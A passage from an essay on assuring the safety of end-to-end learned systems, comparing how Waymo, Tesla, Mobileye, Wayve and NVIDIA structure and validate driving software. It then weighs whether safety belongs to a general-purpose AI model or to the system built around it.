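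Engineers can test a detector on stored images because its output doesn't affect the next image, but the path a driving network chooses changes what the car's cameras see next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying a recorded drive to stepping into a video in which the traffic ignores everything you do. Once the new network brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recording no longer shows what the cameras would see. The team then needs a simulator and evidence that it is accurate enough.

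Demonstrating the failure rate also becomes much harder, which is a bigger loss. A single network has to fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies, and showing that takes about a hundred times as many test emergencies as showing 1 in 100 for each of two independent paths. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* makes a similar argument for keeping a camera subsystem separate from a radar and laser subsystem. Mobileye claims that validating a separate subsystem takes tens of thousands of hours of data, while a system that merges the sensors early needs hundreds of millions of hours for every software update. This saving also depends on the two subsystems failing independently.

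Accidents also become harder to explain. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace how Uber's system had handled the woman from the labels and predicted paths it assigned to her. If a network outputs only the car's planned path, that output can show that the car was going to drive on, but not whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or predicted that she would stop.

This matters even if the average failure rate is low. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) argues that a self-driving system must fail no more often than people do and must also eliminate unreasonable risks. A maker will struggle to show that it has dealt with a particular risk if it can't explain how the network handles that risk.

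### What developers say they build

Companies that describe their own driving software are also advertising it, so their accounts need some caution.

Tesla makes the strongest public case for a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, concedes that modular software was easier to debug, but says that human values proved too hard to write as code. One of his examples, in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is how to handle a puddle when the oncoming lane is empty. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, reproduces a post in which he also calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined".

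He has a point about the interface, because nobody has a complete list of what a planner needs to know about a pedestrian. Some support also comes from outside Tesla. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that a prediction module may do well on its own measure by concentrating on easily predicted road users and neglecting rare behaviour such as jaywalking. A module can therefore meet its requirement without making the car safer.

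Wayve, a British company, also says that it trains one network for the whole driving task. But Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and could find no details of how it works.

According to NVIDIA, its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for most of the driving and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel to add redundancy and set limits. This is a driver-assistance system, so a person still has to supervise it. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes the same combination in a car intended to drive itself.

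Engineers can apply conventional requirements to the second program, but they also have to assure the choice between the two programs' paths. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car picked the safer and more comfortable path. NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq said this was usually the network's. Both programs ran on one chip, so the team would have to show that a fault in the chip can't disable both. The conventional program must also detect the pedestrian well enough to reject the network's path when it is unsafe.

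Mobileye argues for separate parts throughout, and its *Compound AI* (2025) describes dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting, together with RSS, the company's written rules for safe distances. Mobileye sells this design but has published reasons that others can check.

One concerns how long it takes to remove rare failures by collecting data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a million cars that each drive for an hour a day. The cars have 1,000 kinds of rare failure, each of which occurs once in a billion hours, so one failure of some kind occurs every million hours. To reach one in 10 million hours, the target Mobileye discusses with carmakers, developers must eliminate 900 kinds. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this takes about three years, at one a day. That is too optimistic even on their own assumptions, because failures become less frequent as developers fix them.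 With 200 kinds left, the fleet encounters one only every five days. The total comes to

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or about 6.3 years, provided that each retraining fixes one kind of failure without creating another.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, add a reason why networks learn rare cases slowly from recorded driving. Many common scenes have several right answers, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it, and a recording shows only one. Training therefore keeps making random adjustments even after the network has learned those scenes. If a rare case makes up a share p of T training examples, its useful effect grows in proportion to pT. The random effect grows in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of values that describe an input. The ratio between them is

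pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

To keep this ratio the same for a case ten times rarer, developers need a hundred times as many examples. This favours a separate detector, because the question of whether a pedestrian is present usually has one right answer. However, the result comes from an artificial problem and a very small network, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say it doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

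Waymo's design, as described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), lies in between. It has three learned modules that developers train together. The first combines sensor data and lists objects, the second uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, and the third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate layer then checks the path. Engineers can compare the list of objects with what was there, but the modules also exchange codes that they learned in training and engineers didn't design. The path may therefore depend on information that isn't in the list.

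The checking layer is itself partly learned. Waymo says the layer uses AI techniques to test each path against physical limits and traffic laws. The module that generates the path also supplies signals for checking it, and neither post explains how well the layer can detect a pedestrian the main system has missed. Waymo derives its simulator and its automated critic from the same underlying model as the driver, so all three could share a weakness.

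Waymo's example of an unusual scene is a burning vehicle beside clear lanes. Its vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around, whereas a monitor that checked only distances would accept a path past the fire. Mobileye treats decisions that require reasoning about the whole scene as not affecting safety, but Waymo's example suggests that they sometimes do.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour its head start, and that its experience doesn't settle the debate. Waymo's crash record can't settle it either, because it doesn't show how the cars would perform without their modules and checking layer. According to Understanding AI, the companies probably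 differ less than they claim, and Wayve will probably need parts that are easier to test before it can sell its system widely.

### A model with no particular system

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, wants one network that the company can quickly adapt to many customers' needs, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. General-purpose language models have a much wider range of uses. The same model may write marketing emails, software and voyage plans for ships, so its developer can't know which systems it will be part of.

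In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most questions about safety make no sense when asked about a model alone. Their example is phishing. A phishing email can look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the web page it links to, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They would put the main defences outside the model, for example in email scanners.

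Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to many other kinds of failure. They also accept exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

Jeffrey Snover, an engineer who had attended a workshop on Leveson's methods, makes a closer argument about accidents in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*. He compares a model to a hard disk, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody builds it into a system. A program that can answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless, but the same model could kill people if it recommended diagnoses in an emergency room without a doctor. Snover admits that the comparison is imperfect because disks come with measured failure rates and models don't. He calls the lack of such measurements the field's most important unsolved problem. So engineers need evidence about the model even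 if only systems can be safe or unsafe.

Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum from systems in which AI only does perception to systems in which it does everything. Developers train language models to suppress bad outputs, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to remain imperfect because each defect is rare and there are enormously many of them. They conclude that a system built around such a model needs external checking, which will probably involve more AI because the task itself requires AI. Still, a conventional program can check some answers that it couldn't have produced. For example, it can add up the length of a delivery route that a model proposes. For a general office assistant, though, even specifying a correct answer is hard.

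Using one model to check another raises the problem of common causes again. McDermid, Jia and Habli warn in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that adapted versions of a single model may share its weaknesses. To judge an external check, engineers therefore need to know how developers trained both models.

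A general-purpose model also has uses too varied for anyone to analyse them all. ISO 26262 lets engineers analyse a component as a "safety element out of context", before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a carmaker might fit a motor to each wheel or a single motor to the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses and no single ODD.

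In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. A practical reason to agree is that a model's developer can test for a problem once and warn every company that uses the model. If the model tends to invent drug doses, for example, each company can add a check, but without a warning each has to discover the problem first.

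McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case with a separate argument for the general-purpose model, based on tests and on experts' attempts to make it misbehave. Other arguments would cover the version adapted to a specific purpose and the system that uses it. The developer would report general weaknesses, and the system's engineers would work out their local effects. For example, if a driving model trained on French roads is sensitive to distribution shift, engineers in Germany would ask whether German signs are different, or are a different size and so can be read from a different distance. Connecting the two levels is still a research problem. But the proposal is compatible with treating safety as a system-level property, because the argument about the model is used as evidence and doesn't have to show that every system containing the model is safe.

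The absorption view assumes that each part has a function narrow enough for its own requirement and failure rate, and this is the first assumption to fail as the learned part grows. An end-to-end driving network still has a boundary with the rest of the car, and a radar and some conventional code can still check whether its path hits something. But its function is now the whole driving task, and the team can't derive a miss rate for pedestrians from that alone. A general-purpose language model's output is also hard to check, because its users often can't define a correct answer in advance.
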